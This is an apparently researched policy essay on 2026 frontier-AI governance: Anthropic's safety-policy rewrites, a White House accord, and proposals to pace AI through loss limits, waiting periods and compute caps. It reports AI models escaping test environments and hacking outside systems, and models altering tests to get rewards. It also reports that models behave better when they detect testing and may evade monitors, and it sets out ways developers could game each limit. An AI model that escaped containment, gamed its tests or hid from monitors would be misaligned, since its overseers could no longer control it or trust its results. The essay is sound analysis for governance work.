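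A law of this kind gives companies a reason to make vague promises, because a prosecutor can more easily prove that a company broke a precise one. Companies can also put their promises in documents that the law may not cover. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and addresses SB 53's requirements in a separate compliance framework, so the thresholds that outsiders discuss most may not be the ones California can enforce. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* criticizes companies for grading themselves against standards they wrote.

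### Rewriting the thresholds as models approach them

Anthropic has published nine versions of its safety policy since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. It logs the changes and often explains them, which makes its record easier to criticise than the records of companies that explain less.

Some early revisions relaxed requirements that had become slightly awkward for the company. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months so that testers would not have to rush. On 14 May 2025 it narrowed its ASL-3 security standard. The standard already exempted Anthropic from protecting against highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state, and the change extended that exemption to all sophisticated insiders. Eight days later Anthropic released the first model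 to which it applied the standard.

The largest revision came on 24 February 2026, two weeks after the note on Opus 4.6. Anthropic replaced the threshold for automating one entry-level researcher, which it could barely rule out, with one for replacing its whole research staff or doubling the pace of progress. In place of the old duty, the new policy requires Anthropic to report regularly on its models' risks and sets a separate threshold for models that could plausibly sabotage important work. That threshold may apply well before a model can replace anyone.

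The same rewrite changed Anthropic's position on pausing. In earlier versions, Anthropic committed not to train or deploy models beyond a threshold without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company says it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. It also made some commitments that apply when it can be confident that competitors are doing the same, and in April it added a reminder that it could still pause.

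In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as the result of more than two years' experience with the policy. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that Anthropic had broken promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. The research institute GovAI was more favourable in its analysis, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It preferred honesty about constraints to commitments that a company would not keep in practice, but worried that competitors would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Anthropic's argument about competitors is serious, but it was just as true in 2023, and a promise to stop alone is only useful if the company still keeps it after learning that others have not stopped.

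Later edits show how much can depend on a few words. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), from April, defined the doubling of AI progress against the pace the company would expect without significant help from AI. If AI developers normally achieve the equivalent of 9 times more compute each year, counting both extra chips and better algorithms, then two years of progress in one would be

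9 × 9 = 81 times

By July the pace also had to be double the fastest that Anthropic had observed over at least three generations of models without such help. Doubling the pace means fitting two years of progress into one, so if the fastest pace was a 12-fold gain per year, the requirement would be a 12 × 12 = 144-fold gain. This protects against mistaking an ordinary burst of progress for automation, but also makes the threshold harder to cross.

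In May, Anthropic revised its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, lowering the damage required but raising the level of help a model must be able to give. The April version covered models that could "significantly help" expert-backed teams cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The new version covers weapons that might do only as much damage as COVID-19, but the model must be able to "functionally substitute" for a scarce specialist. Anthropic said the new wording better tracked the threat. An outsider can't easily tell whether the threshold rose or fell overall, because that depends on which models would have crossed the old version but not the new one.

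Such revisions are hard to avoid when a company learns what its thresholds mean only as models get near them. The conflict of interest would be smaller if somebody outside the company had to approve the revisions. Anthropic itself recommends that third parties eventually decide which developers must make a case that their systems are safe and which cases are good enough.

### The White House accord

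The accord that President Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on 29 September 2026 leaves those decisions with the companies. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the accord's four commitments, which apply to companies that train and deploy "frontier models".

| Each company should have | What an outsider could check |
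|---|---|
| "robust internal controls" on its models' abilities and alignment, and to stop them hacking other systems | whether a hacking incident has become public, but not whether the controls were robust |
| an internal team that makes sure the controls work and deals with problems | very little without access to the company |
| an independent external auditor or evaluator | whether the company has hired one, but not how much the auditor saw |
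| an independent board committee that receives the reports | whether the committee exists and who sits on it |

Besides "robust", the commitments leave "frontier", "alignment" and "independent" undefined. A company must monitor its models for dangerous abilities in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, but the accord sets no capability threshold at which it must add a safeguard, delay a release or tell the government. If an auditor reported that the monitoring worked perfectly and that the model could help to build a weapon, the company would meet all four commitments by passing the report to its board and dealing with whatever counted as an "issue".

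A company that never appointed an auditor or a board committee would clearly be in breach. The promise about hacking is also fairly concrete, because unauthorised access to a computer is an event with an identifiable time and victim. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all recently disclosed that models had got out of their test environments, and that Anthropic had reported four cases of unauthorised access to outside systems. The companies promised controls "to ensure that their models do not hack". On a strict reading, the next such incident would be a breach. A company's lawyer would say that it promised controls, not perfect results, and the accord names nobody to decide which reading is correct.

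Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told reporters that it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility". The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which could supply some of the missing definitions, and the text leaves room for later legislation. Until then, a company could make its promise enforceable by copying the four commitments into the framework it publishes under SB 53. California's Attorney General could then take the company to court if it failed to hire an auditor.

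## The 2026 proposal to limit AI by prediction loss

The companies that signed the White House accord in September 2026 agreed to work out common standards later. Eight weeks after the accord, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers should compare their models by loss, the average error of a model's predictions of unseen text, and use the results to inform shared safety standards. Sam Altman said in a post that discussing the measure could further the accord's goals (quoted in thezvi, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026).

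Loss measures how well a model has learned to predict text by the end of pretraining. It falls between training compute, which measures what goes into a model, and capability tests, which measure what the finished model can do. If engineers use a better algorithm to train a stronger model with the same compute, the loss is lower. A limit on loss would therefore account for better algorithms, which are the main reason compute thresholds become outdated.

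### How predictions become one number

A pretrained model reads a text and gives every possible next token a probability. Its loss depends on the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next:

loss = −(1/n) × Σ ln p

Here n is the number of tokens, p is the probability the model assigned to each correct token, and Σ means summing over all the tokens. If a text has three tokens and the model assigned them probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, the loss is (0.22 + 0.69 + 2.30) ÷ 3 ≈ 1.07. The unit is the nat, named after the natural logarithm.

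Perplexity is the same quantity on another scale:

perplexity = e^loss

A loss of 1.07 gives a perplexity of about 2.9, which means that the model's predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among 2.9 equally likely tokens. The "log-perplexity" that OpenAI publishes is the logarithm of perplexity, which is the same as the loss. The table converts the figures that overfeed.news gives in *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), assuming, as is usual, natural logarithms. The last column is the geometric average of the probabilities that the model gave to the correct tokens.

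| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| The model that began producing major mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Range in which OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | about 50% |

Lower loss means a stronger model, so a limit on loss sets a minimum. Developers would promise not to train a model whose loss is below it.

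The table also shows why the floor would be hard to choose. An early chatbot and a model that does groundbreaking mathematics differ by ten percentage points in the last column, and the formula doesn't show which abilities appear at which loss. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which points on OpenAI's scale.

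### The proposal and its caveats

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, writes that under Pachocki's plan, developers would each adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. They would then commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone.

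Suppose the first limit is 0.70 and a company's latest pretrained model scores 0.73. The company can keep using and improving that model. If it forecasts that its next model will score 0.69, it has to reach the milestone first, perhaps by showing that its monitors catch 99 per cent of planted attempts at sabotage. The milestone needs a definition as exact as the limit's formula, but there is no standard unit for measuring how well people understand a model. A company that wanted to proceed could therefore argue about the milestone even if everyone agreed about the loss.

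Pachocki chose loss for several reasons, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Loss sums up a broad range of abilities in one number and does not saturate as easily as ordinary tests. It can give early warning of abilities that nobody has tested for. A developer can also measure it before reinforcement learning, which may introduce risky behaviour.

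OpenAI cautioned that chain-of-thought reasoning, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering, does not lower a model's perplexity, so a model that solves harder problems by thinking longer gets no better score. OpenAI also acknowledged that it had only a small amount of held-out text, which is text kept out of training for use in testing. Pachocki wrote that publishing the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood. He accepted this because he thought shared safety measures were urgent.

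On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published a broader essay. As The Next Web reported, they proposed evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, with developers showing adequate safeguards before passing each one, and suggested perplexity as the measure. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. But the essay gives no numerical limit, and a loss value doesn't show how a model compares with humans. Someone would have to use other tests to decide how far beyond human ability a model with a loss of 0.70 is.

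### How fast loss is falling

The number matters a great deal because the pace of progress changed in 2026. OpenAI released figures for 13 models, measured on the same held-out part of its own code. Cotra and Denain of METR found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The ratio depends on how one fits the trend, and METR's range is four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

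OpenAI's best unreleased model in November scored 0.732. At the recent pace, the company would reach a limit of 0.70 in

(0.732 − 0.70) ÷ 0.156 ≈ 0.2 years

or about ten weeks. At the earlier pace it would take about 17 months. Negotiators who set a limit by the old trend might find that developers had passed it before the agreement took effect.

The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of OpenAI's curve was an artefact of the measurement. thezvi doubts this but considers it possible. It could happen if recent models train on more code, because they would then predict OpenAI's code better without having improved as much at everything else. If AI models wrote some of the test code, later models from the same company might also predict it unusually well.

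There is some evidence against the first explanation. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured 19 open models on web text, code and a miscellaneous mixture, all written after the models' training data ended. Scores on the three kinds of text were closely correlated, and using one instead of another made little difference to the results. However, Ivanov could not test OpenAI's models or its private code.

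Anthropic's curve, which Kaplan published on 4 December, is better evidence because it comes from a different company and different text. According to figures in 机器之心, Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.020 a year between March 2023 and April 2026, then roughly twice as fast, by about 0.043 a year, up to its newest unreleased model in November. An artefact specific to OpenAI's code would not have caused this acceleration, so pretraining probably did speed up in 2026, but perhaps by much less than a factor of seven.

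METR also noticed that two indices of finished models' abilities, one from Epoch AI and one of its own, show no matching acceleration. Three METR researchers offered a tentative explanation on 5 December. They suggested that models also differ in how well they use a long output to work through a problem, and that progress in this skill can raise test scores while loss barely changes. OpenAI's models may have improved mainly in this way before 2026 and more through pretraining afterwards. If so, the same fall in loss can accompany a large gain in ability in one year and a small one in another, which makes it harder to choose a limit and keep it unchanged.

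### The same text with two different scores

Loss is an average per token, and developers decide what counts as a token. Suppose two models predict a document equally well, each with a total loss of 900 nats. The first model's tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, divides the document into 1,000 pieces. The second uses longer tokens and needs only 900:

First model: 900 ÷ 1,000 = 0.90 nats per token

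Second model: 900 ÷ 900 = 1.00 nats per token

A limit of 0.95 would prohibit the first model and allow the second. A developer close to the limit could therefore stay within it by switching to longer tokens, and could truthfully say that they also make a model cheaper to run.

OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi mentions a concern that the published curve may not correct for this. If the new tokenizer split the test code into 5 per cent fewer tokens, a model that would have scored 0.865 under the old one would score 0.91, the same as GPT-4, and the chart would show no improvement.

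This problem is simple to solve by dividing each model's total loss on a text by the same count. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* multiplies each model's loss per token by its number of tokens to get its total loss, then divides by the token count of a common tokenizer. Dividing by the number of bytes, the units in which computers store text, works just as well. Marin's *Perplexity Gap Analysis* describes software that scores models in bits per byte on identical documents. If the document in the example is 3,600 bytes long, both models score 900 ÷ 3,600 = 0.25 nats per byte, or about 0.36 bits.

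The choice of test text matters more. OpenAI measures loss on its own code, while Anthropic uses its own data and units. Claude 1, from 2023, scores 0.313 on Anthropic's scale. A treaty that banned models with a loss below 0.70, without specifying the test, would have prohibited Claude 1 but allowed every model on OpenAI's chart, including far stronger ones. The parties would need a common test set, much as the nuclear powers needed a common method for estimating the size of an explosion from seismic readings.

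Testing every company's model on the same text would make their scores comparable, but the text would have to stay secret. A company that knew the text could remove similar material from its model's training data, which would raise the model's loss on the test and help keep that loss above the floor. An outsider would therefore have to hold the text, and the company would have to let that outsider run an unreleased model.

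The parties would also have to agree on the mixture of text. If most of it were English, a model trained mainly on Chinese would tend to score worse and have more room above the floor than an equally able model trained mainly on English. Ivanov found that scores on individual datasets did not always match as closely as scores on broad mixtures, which is a reason to use many kinds of text.

### Making a model look worse

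A developer can make a model predict badly on purpose, even if the test is secret and measured in bytes. Ivanov's example is a model that never writes the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any text containing that letter, so its perplexity on such text is infinite, no matter how capable it is.

A subtler version would be more useful to a cheat. Suppose a company makes its model put 5 per cent of its probability, at every step, on a meaningless symbol that never appears in real text. The probability of every correct token falls to 95 per cent of what it was, and the loss rises by

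−ln 0.95 ≈ 0.051

A model with a true score of 0.69 now scores 0.74, above a limit of 0.70. Setting the software to ignore the symbol restores the original model. This trick would hide about four months of progress at the 2026 pace, or more than two years at the earlier pace.

An inspector who could examine the model would soon find the symbol. The methods that worry Kaplan are harder to call cheating because each is an ordinary training choice. Developers usually lower a model's loss by making smaller and smaller adjustments towards the end of pretraining, and they could change that schedule. They could add a second training objective alongside next-token prediction, or use text diffusion, which produces a passage by gradually refining it. They could also leave the test documents in a format unlike the training data. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks such choices can raise the loss without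 weakening the model after reinforcement learning.

He adds that a worse loss costs a company almost nothing, because customers do not pay for loss. To get a worse score on a capability index, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about it, and auditors have a better chance of catching a lie.

This is a strong objection to using loss alone, though it may understate what an inspector could do. Companies use loss to forecast how capable a model will be, as Kaplan points out, so their engineers would probably keep an undistorted figure for their own planning. An inspector with access to internal records could ask for that figure, but a rule that relied on published figures would be without this check.

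### Gains that loss does not show

A loss figure doesn't reflect anything a model learns after pretraining. To show how much this leaves out, Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. Epoch estimates that the leading models gain about 16.6 points a year on its own version. The figures below come from 机器之心. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the same comparison for the first four models.

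| OpenAI model | Loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

The first three models have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. A limit of 0.89 would have prohibited GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of about 0.279, but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on the index. Kaplan concludes that a model's loss roughly predicts its minimum capability, but not its maximum.

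Ivanov tried to measure how much a limit on loss would slow progress. Using open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, Ivanov fitted a formula that predicts a model's score on Epoch's index from its loss and release date. Among models with equal loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models overall gained 13.3 points a year, so

6.9 ÷ 13.3 ≈ 52 per cent

of the progress would have continued with loss held fixed. The uncertainty range runs from 35 to 75 per cent. If the result applied to the leading companies, a limit on loss could at most roughly halve the speed of progress, and two years' worth of gains would take about four.

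Ivanov does not know whether it applies to them. Companies that could no longer improve pretraining would put more money and people into other ways of improving their models, which would reduce the slowdown. But pretraining seems to have improved unusually fast at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, so a limit might slow them more than it would have slowed the makers of open models. Halving the pace could still be worthwhile, but it is much less than the word "limit" suggests, because models would keep getting stronger even if every developer complied.

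### Pushing work into reinforcement learning

Finally, Kaplan objects that this shift of effort could make models more dangerous. If an agreement limits only pretraining, companies will take smaller, cheaper pretrained models and train them much more heavily with reinforcement learning. They could also move ordinary next-token prediction into the reinforcement-learning stage, where the loss measurement would no longer cover it.

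In reinforcement learning, engineers sometimes reward the wrong thing. If a programming exercise gives full marks whenever the tests pass, a model may learn to alter the tests. Anthropic has thousands of training environments, and 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) reports evidence from the company that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. The harder a developer trains a model on a faulty exercise, the stronger the bad habit becomes.

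Kaplan also published results from automated audits of four Claude models post-trained at about the same time. Lower scores mean less misaligned behaviour.

| Model, from weakest to strongest pretraining | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

The models with stronger pretraining behaved better, which fits Kaplan's view that such models learn the intended lesson from alignment training more easily. But four models from one company are weak evidence, and he calls the result preliminary. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested, so it may have scored well partly because it behaves better when it detects a test.

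OpenAI's side also has a real argument. Companies monitor models partly by reading their written reasoning, but as loss falls, a model can do more tasks without writing any reasoning down. OpenAI found this in its own models, and also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning had become somewhat harder to read. A limit on loss would slow that trend. Kaplan accepts the danger but expects monitoring models to improve as well, and thinks restricting pretraining while leaving reinforcement learning unrestricted is the greater risk. Nobody has published an experiment comparing the two risks directly.

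### Loss compared with training compute

Despite these objections, training compute is no better as a measure. Compute figures can include reinforcement learning, as they do in California and Europe, but they have become a poor guide to how capable a model is. On the day of Kaplan's reply, the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 had been trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in California and New York, and many with far less. They included models that were the most capable of their time.

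Kaplan wrote that better algorithms had made total training compute a much worse indicator of ability than loss. He thought a developer might stay among the leaders without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in one training run, even if it didn't limit its own pace of research. Since June 2026, Anthropic has asked for the threshold in such laws to be lowered to 10^25 FLOP. Better algorithms would eventually make that threshold outdated too. They would not do the same to a floor on loss, because it applies to a pretrained model however little compute the developer used to train it.

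People outside the two companies made a similar case. A METR staff member who posts as Tenobrus was unsure that perplexity was exactly the right measure for pacing AI, but thought it was much better than compute alone, because much of the acceleration in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently. Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote METR's analysis, called perplexity a natural measure for setting limits.

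A limit on loss is harder for outsiders to check than a limit on compute. A company that rents out chips can estimate how much compute a customer uses, but not the loss of the customer's model. To check a loss figure, someone has to run the pretrained model on agreed text and confirm that it is the same model the company went on to develop. Rival governments would find that much harder to accept than a count of chips.

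### Kaplan's alternative

thezvi had complained that Anthropic preferred capability tests but had failed to name a concrete measure. Kaplan's reply named one. He would keep loss as an early warning and add a post-training score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index. Developers would also test whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it, and track how much AI speeds up AI research and how far humans remain involved. He links these measurements to a proposed delay before companies use a new model for research.

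The index would have reflected the gains in o1 and o3 that did not show up in loss. It would also bring back problems that companies already have with capability thresholds. Scores depend on the software and settings around a model, and Anthropic's comparison tested Claude in its best internal configuration but OpenAI's models in their public one. A company that wanted a low score could choose a weak configuration. Kaplan's point is that the company would then be selling a worse product, but this does not apply to a model it keeps for itself. Anthropic's strongest internal model in November scored 186.3, almost seven points above the best Claude on sale.

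For those models, Kaplan relies on embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to employees', whom both Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit. These evaluators could choose the configuration themselves and test models that no customer has seen, but they would still have to wait for the model to exist. A developer can forecast loss before an expensive pretraining run and measure it before reinforcement learning begins, but an index score that includes the effects of reinforcement learning is available only after the company has trained the model that the limit was meant to prevent.

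## Waiting periods and compute caps for AI-led research

The delay Kaplan mentioned, before a company uses a new model for research, comes from *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay that Anthropic's chief executive published four days earlier. In it, Amodei (2026) asks Congress for a law that would include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI models help to build better ones. Unlike a limit on compute or loss, which restricts which models a company may train, this speed limit would let the company train the model but temporarily restrict what work the model may do.

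Amodei thinks recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a spectrum, and that people are wrong to treat it as something a company either does or doesn't do. At one end, AI companies have for years used models to write code that filters training data and to make chips do arithmetic more efficiently. At the other end, which he calls "full RSI", a model would build its successor, which would build the next one, with no human taking part or understanding the work. He believes AI may soon be capable of full RSI and that any company would be unwise to try it.

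To draw a line between these extremes, he proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could lengthen. Suppose a company finishes a new model on 1 June. With a 60-day wait, its researchers would have to keep using the previous model until 31 July. They could spend that time studying the new model before it influenced the design of the next one.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period as an experiment and may lengthen it, Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. The new model can still do safety and security work during the wait, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*.

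| | Proposed law | Anthropic's version |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 60 to 90 days at first | 14 days |
| Which models | frontier models with "significantly greater capabilities" | each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities" |
| Forbidden work | anything that would "enhance the capabilities" of future frontier models | "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models" |

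Twelve days before the essay, Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that people wanted to "pace" AI but "no one knows what that means". Amodei's outline is far more definite than the slogan, but the last two rows of the table still leave plenty of room for a lawyer to argue that a company may keep going.

### Which models, and from what date

Any further training changes a model's parameters, so strictly speaking, each round of fine-tuning makes a new model. A new scaffold can also make an old model a much better researcher without any training, and a waiting period for new models would not cover that. In one of Anthropic's tests, a new scaffold sharply raised the performance of Claude Opus 4.6.

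Anthropic's phrase "advances the frontier" could refer to the company's own best model or to the best in the industry. On the second reading, a company slightly behind its rivals could start using every new model immediately.

The pledge also binds only Anthropic. If the company sold a model on the day training ended, a rival could use it for AI research two weeks before Anthropic's own staff could. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) therefore distinguishes waits that apply only inside the company from "uniform" waits that also cover its customers.

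The start date of a waiting period matters as much as its length. Suppose pretraining ends on 1 March and reinforcement learning ends on 15 May. If a 60-day wait starts when pretraining ends, it is over on 30 April, before the model is ready. If it starts when reinforcement learning ends, it lasts until 14 July. A developer that keeps training a model on new tasks every week could argue for whichever date suited it.

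Anthropic's version covers the first 14 days "after training", so on a literal reading it doesn't cover a copy of the model saved a month before training ended. Neither version clearly covers a model that improves itself. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts at a task, so the company could say that no "future" model is involved.

### Which work counts

One of Amodei's own examples shows how hard this is. He lists more efficient chip arithmetic among the "mundane and unremarkable" uses of AI. But if a new model makes training arithmetic 10 per cent faster, the company can do 10 per cent more training on the same chips, which would "enhance the capabilities" of its next model. Read literally, his proposed law would therefore forbid a use of AI he considers harmless.

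The two versions also differ because the law would cover work based on its effect, while Anthropic's pledge covers work based on its purpose. Suppose a company asks its new model to repair faulty programming exercises so that later models can't get full marks by altering the tests. The purpose is to make the later models more honest, but they will probably also become better programmers because they have to solve the exercises. Anthropic's wording seems to permit this project, while the law's seems to forbid it.

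A test based on a project's purpose is hard to enforce because an inspector can't see purpose, and researchers can nearly always describe a project as safety work if it has some safety benefit. If the test is based on the project's effect instead, nobody may know the effect until the work is finished.

### Many small improvements

The word "significantly" leaves the biggest gap, because Amodei doesn't attach a number to it. This example uses a threshold of five points on a capability index like the one Kaplan favours. On Anthropic's version of that index, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5. Claude 3.6 could have started research at once because it gained only 2.9 points, but Claude 3.7 gained 7.6 and would have had to wait.

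A developer in that position could avoid the second wait by saving a copy of the model partway through training, when it would score about 136.7, and putting that copy to work first. The 7.6-point gain then becomes two gains of 3.8, neither of them significant. Four steps of four points each would add 16 points, about as much as the leading models gain in a year, without triggering a wait. A developer might do this with no intent to cheat, since companies have good commercial reasons to release small upgrades often.

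An obvious repair is to compare each new model with the best one that is at least 60 days old, instead of with its immediate predecessor. This would catch a company that took several small steps within a month. But the leading models gain about 16.6 points a year on Epoch's index, so in 60 days they gain

16.6 × (60 ÷ 365) ≈ 2.7 points

A company that improved its models steadily at that rate would never be five points ahead of its own 60-day-old model, so it would never have to wait. To affect such a company, the threshold must be lower than 2.7 points, less than the gap between Claude 3.5 and 3.6. Evaluators may not be able to measure such a small difference reliably. METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

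Drafters could drop the word "significantly" and use the "deployment lag" that elifland and romeo describe. Under this rule, a company may use a model for AI research only if the model is at least a set number of months old, or no more capable than the models the company had that long ago. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggested a lag of perhaps nine months in *How to pace the US frontier*. A company would gain nothing by splitting progress into small steps, because every step has to wait. The drawback is that a corrected version of a faulty model would also have to wait, unless the company could show that the corrected version was no more capable than the older models.

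### How much time a wait would buy

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants a much longer slowdown, has estimated the effect of Amodei's proposals with its own model of AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives these median results:

- A wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027, would delay a superhuman AI researcher by about two months. This is a system as good as the best human researchers, which could fully automate AI research.
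- A 14-day wait would delay it by about two weeks.
- Anthropic's postponement of its next pretraining run by six weeks, from November to January, would delay dangerous capabilities by two or three days.

The last figure is so small because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks the figure is slightly too low and says the estimates for the 60-to-90-day wait are highly uncertain.

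The 60-to-90-day estimate also assumes that the wait applies to every incremental improvement, an assumption Lifland calls generous. Amodei's wording would require a wait only for significant improvements, so a developer that moved in small steps could greatly shorten the delay or avoid it.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same forecasting model to study a later milestone, superintelligence. They found that a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers keep working with the last AI model they were allowed to use, which is only slightly worse. The delay can still exceed the wait because slower research also makes each later model arrive later.

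Amodei has called the wait a "control rod" that keeps the loop of AI building AI from running out of control. In his September essay, he hoped that pacing could provide "even an extra year or two". By these estimates, his proposal would provide much less time than that.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considered the 14-day wait grossly inadequate and thinks Anthropic should stop regardless of what its rivals do. He calculated that if an uncontrollable AI were six Claude generations away, the waits would delay it by 84 days. His figure is more than twice Gould and Bostock's because he assumed, in Anthropic's favour, that no progress happens during a wait.

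In response to this kind of criticism, Amodei argues that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He also points out that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so six weeks is a real sacrifice. Lifland, though critical, sees some value in the 14-day wait as practice for a longer one. A trial would also show which phrases in the pledge cause arguments inside a company trying to comply.

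### Capping the compute spent on research

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, by Lifland's colleagues Dean and Larsen (2026), proposes limiting the share of a company's computing power that goes into making AI more capable. Each company would log every job on its chips, classify the jobs and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An independent auditor would check them. The table shows the paper's example of a company before and after a limit.

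| Use of compute | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Research that improves capabilities | 64 | 19 |
| Serving customers, with the results used for training | 2 | 1 |
| Serving customers, with no such use | 19 | 51 |
| Other research, such as safety | 4 | 11 |
| Monitors that check for misuse | 4 | 11 |
| Idle | 7 | 7 |

The first two rows count towards the cap. They include training, experiments on algorithms and data, and any internal use of models that supports this work. A project counts if it improves capabilities at all, even if it also makes models safer. Nobody has to decide which model is new or whether its gain is significant, because capabilities research counts towards the cap whether an old or a new model does it.

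In their blog post announcing the plan, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would cause a one-year delay in the "intelligence explosion", a rapid acceleration once AI does most AI research. That is much more than the estimates for Amodei's wait, but Larsen and Dean are promoting the cap. In their comparison, elifland and romeo rate caps as only about as good as lags, or slightly better. They would ideally use both, because a cap slows research immediately while a lag has more effect in the long run.

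The obvious way to cheat is to pass research off as serving customers, which the cap doesn't limit. Suppose a company sells access to its best model to a data vendor. The vendor has the model write solutions to a million hard problems and sells them back to the company as training data. The company's logs would show a paying customer, and if the contract forbade storing the conversations, the auditor would have no transcripts to read. Dean and Larsen's rule counts customer traffic that the company trains on, even after paraphrasing, but someone has to trace the training data back to that traffic.

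Dean and Larsen worry most about companies doing research on outside computers and about misclassified projects. They think both could happen without deliberate deception. A team short of compute has a strong reason to see its project as safety research, and its managers have little reason to disagree. Dean and Larsen concede that they can't define capabilities work precisely. They think the exact boundary matters little as long as no work with a large effect on capabilities escapes the cap.

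To expose misclassification, they suggest publishing descriptions of perhaps 30 projects that the company says do not improve capabilities, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they use. If a tenth of that compute really goes to capabilities research, the chance that the sample includes at least one such project is

1 − 0.9^30 ≈ 96 per cent

If the share is only 2 per cent, the chance falls to about 45 per cent. Either way, a reader still has to recognise the project from the company's description. Dean and Larsen think that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent, even if companies tried hard to cheat. If that means 6 per cent of all compute, a company that reported 15 per cent could be using 21 per cent.

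The August proposal by Lifland and colleagues mostly avoids the need to classify research. A company would have to use at least 70 per cent of its compute to serve customers and 25 per cent for safety research whose code and results it published, with limited exceptions. It could still try to advance capabilities with the safety share, but it would usually have to give any discoveries to its competitors.

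A cap on the share of compute used for capabilities work also gets looser as companies buy more chips. In Dean and Larsen's example, that share is 66 per cent before the limit. Under a 15 per cent cap, a company could do as much of this work as before once its total compute had grown 4.4-fold (66 ÷ 15). If the total tripled every year, this would take about 16 months. Better algorithms would shorten that time, so the cap would have to keep falling to have the same effect.

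### What an evaluator inside the company could see

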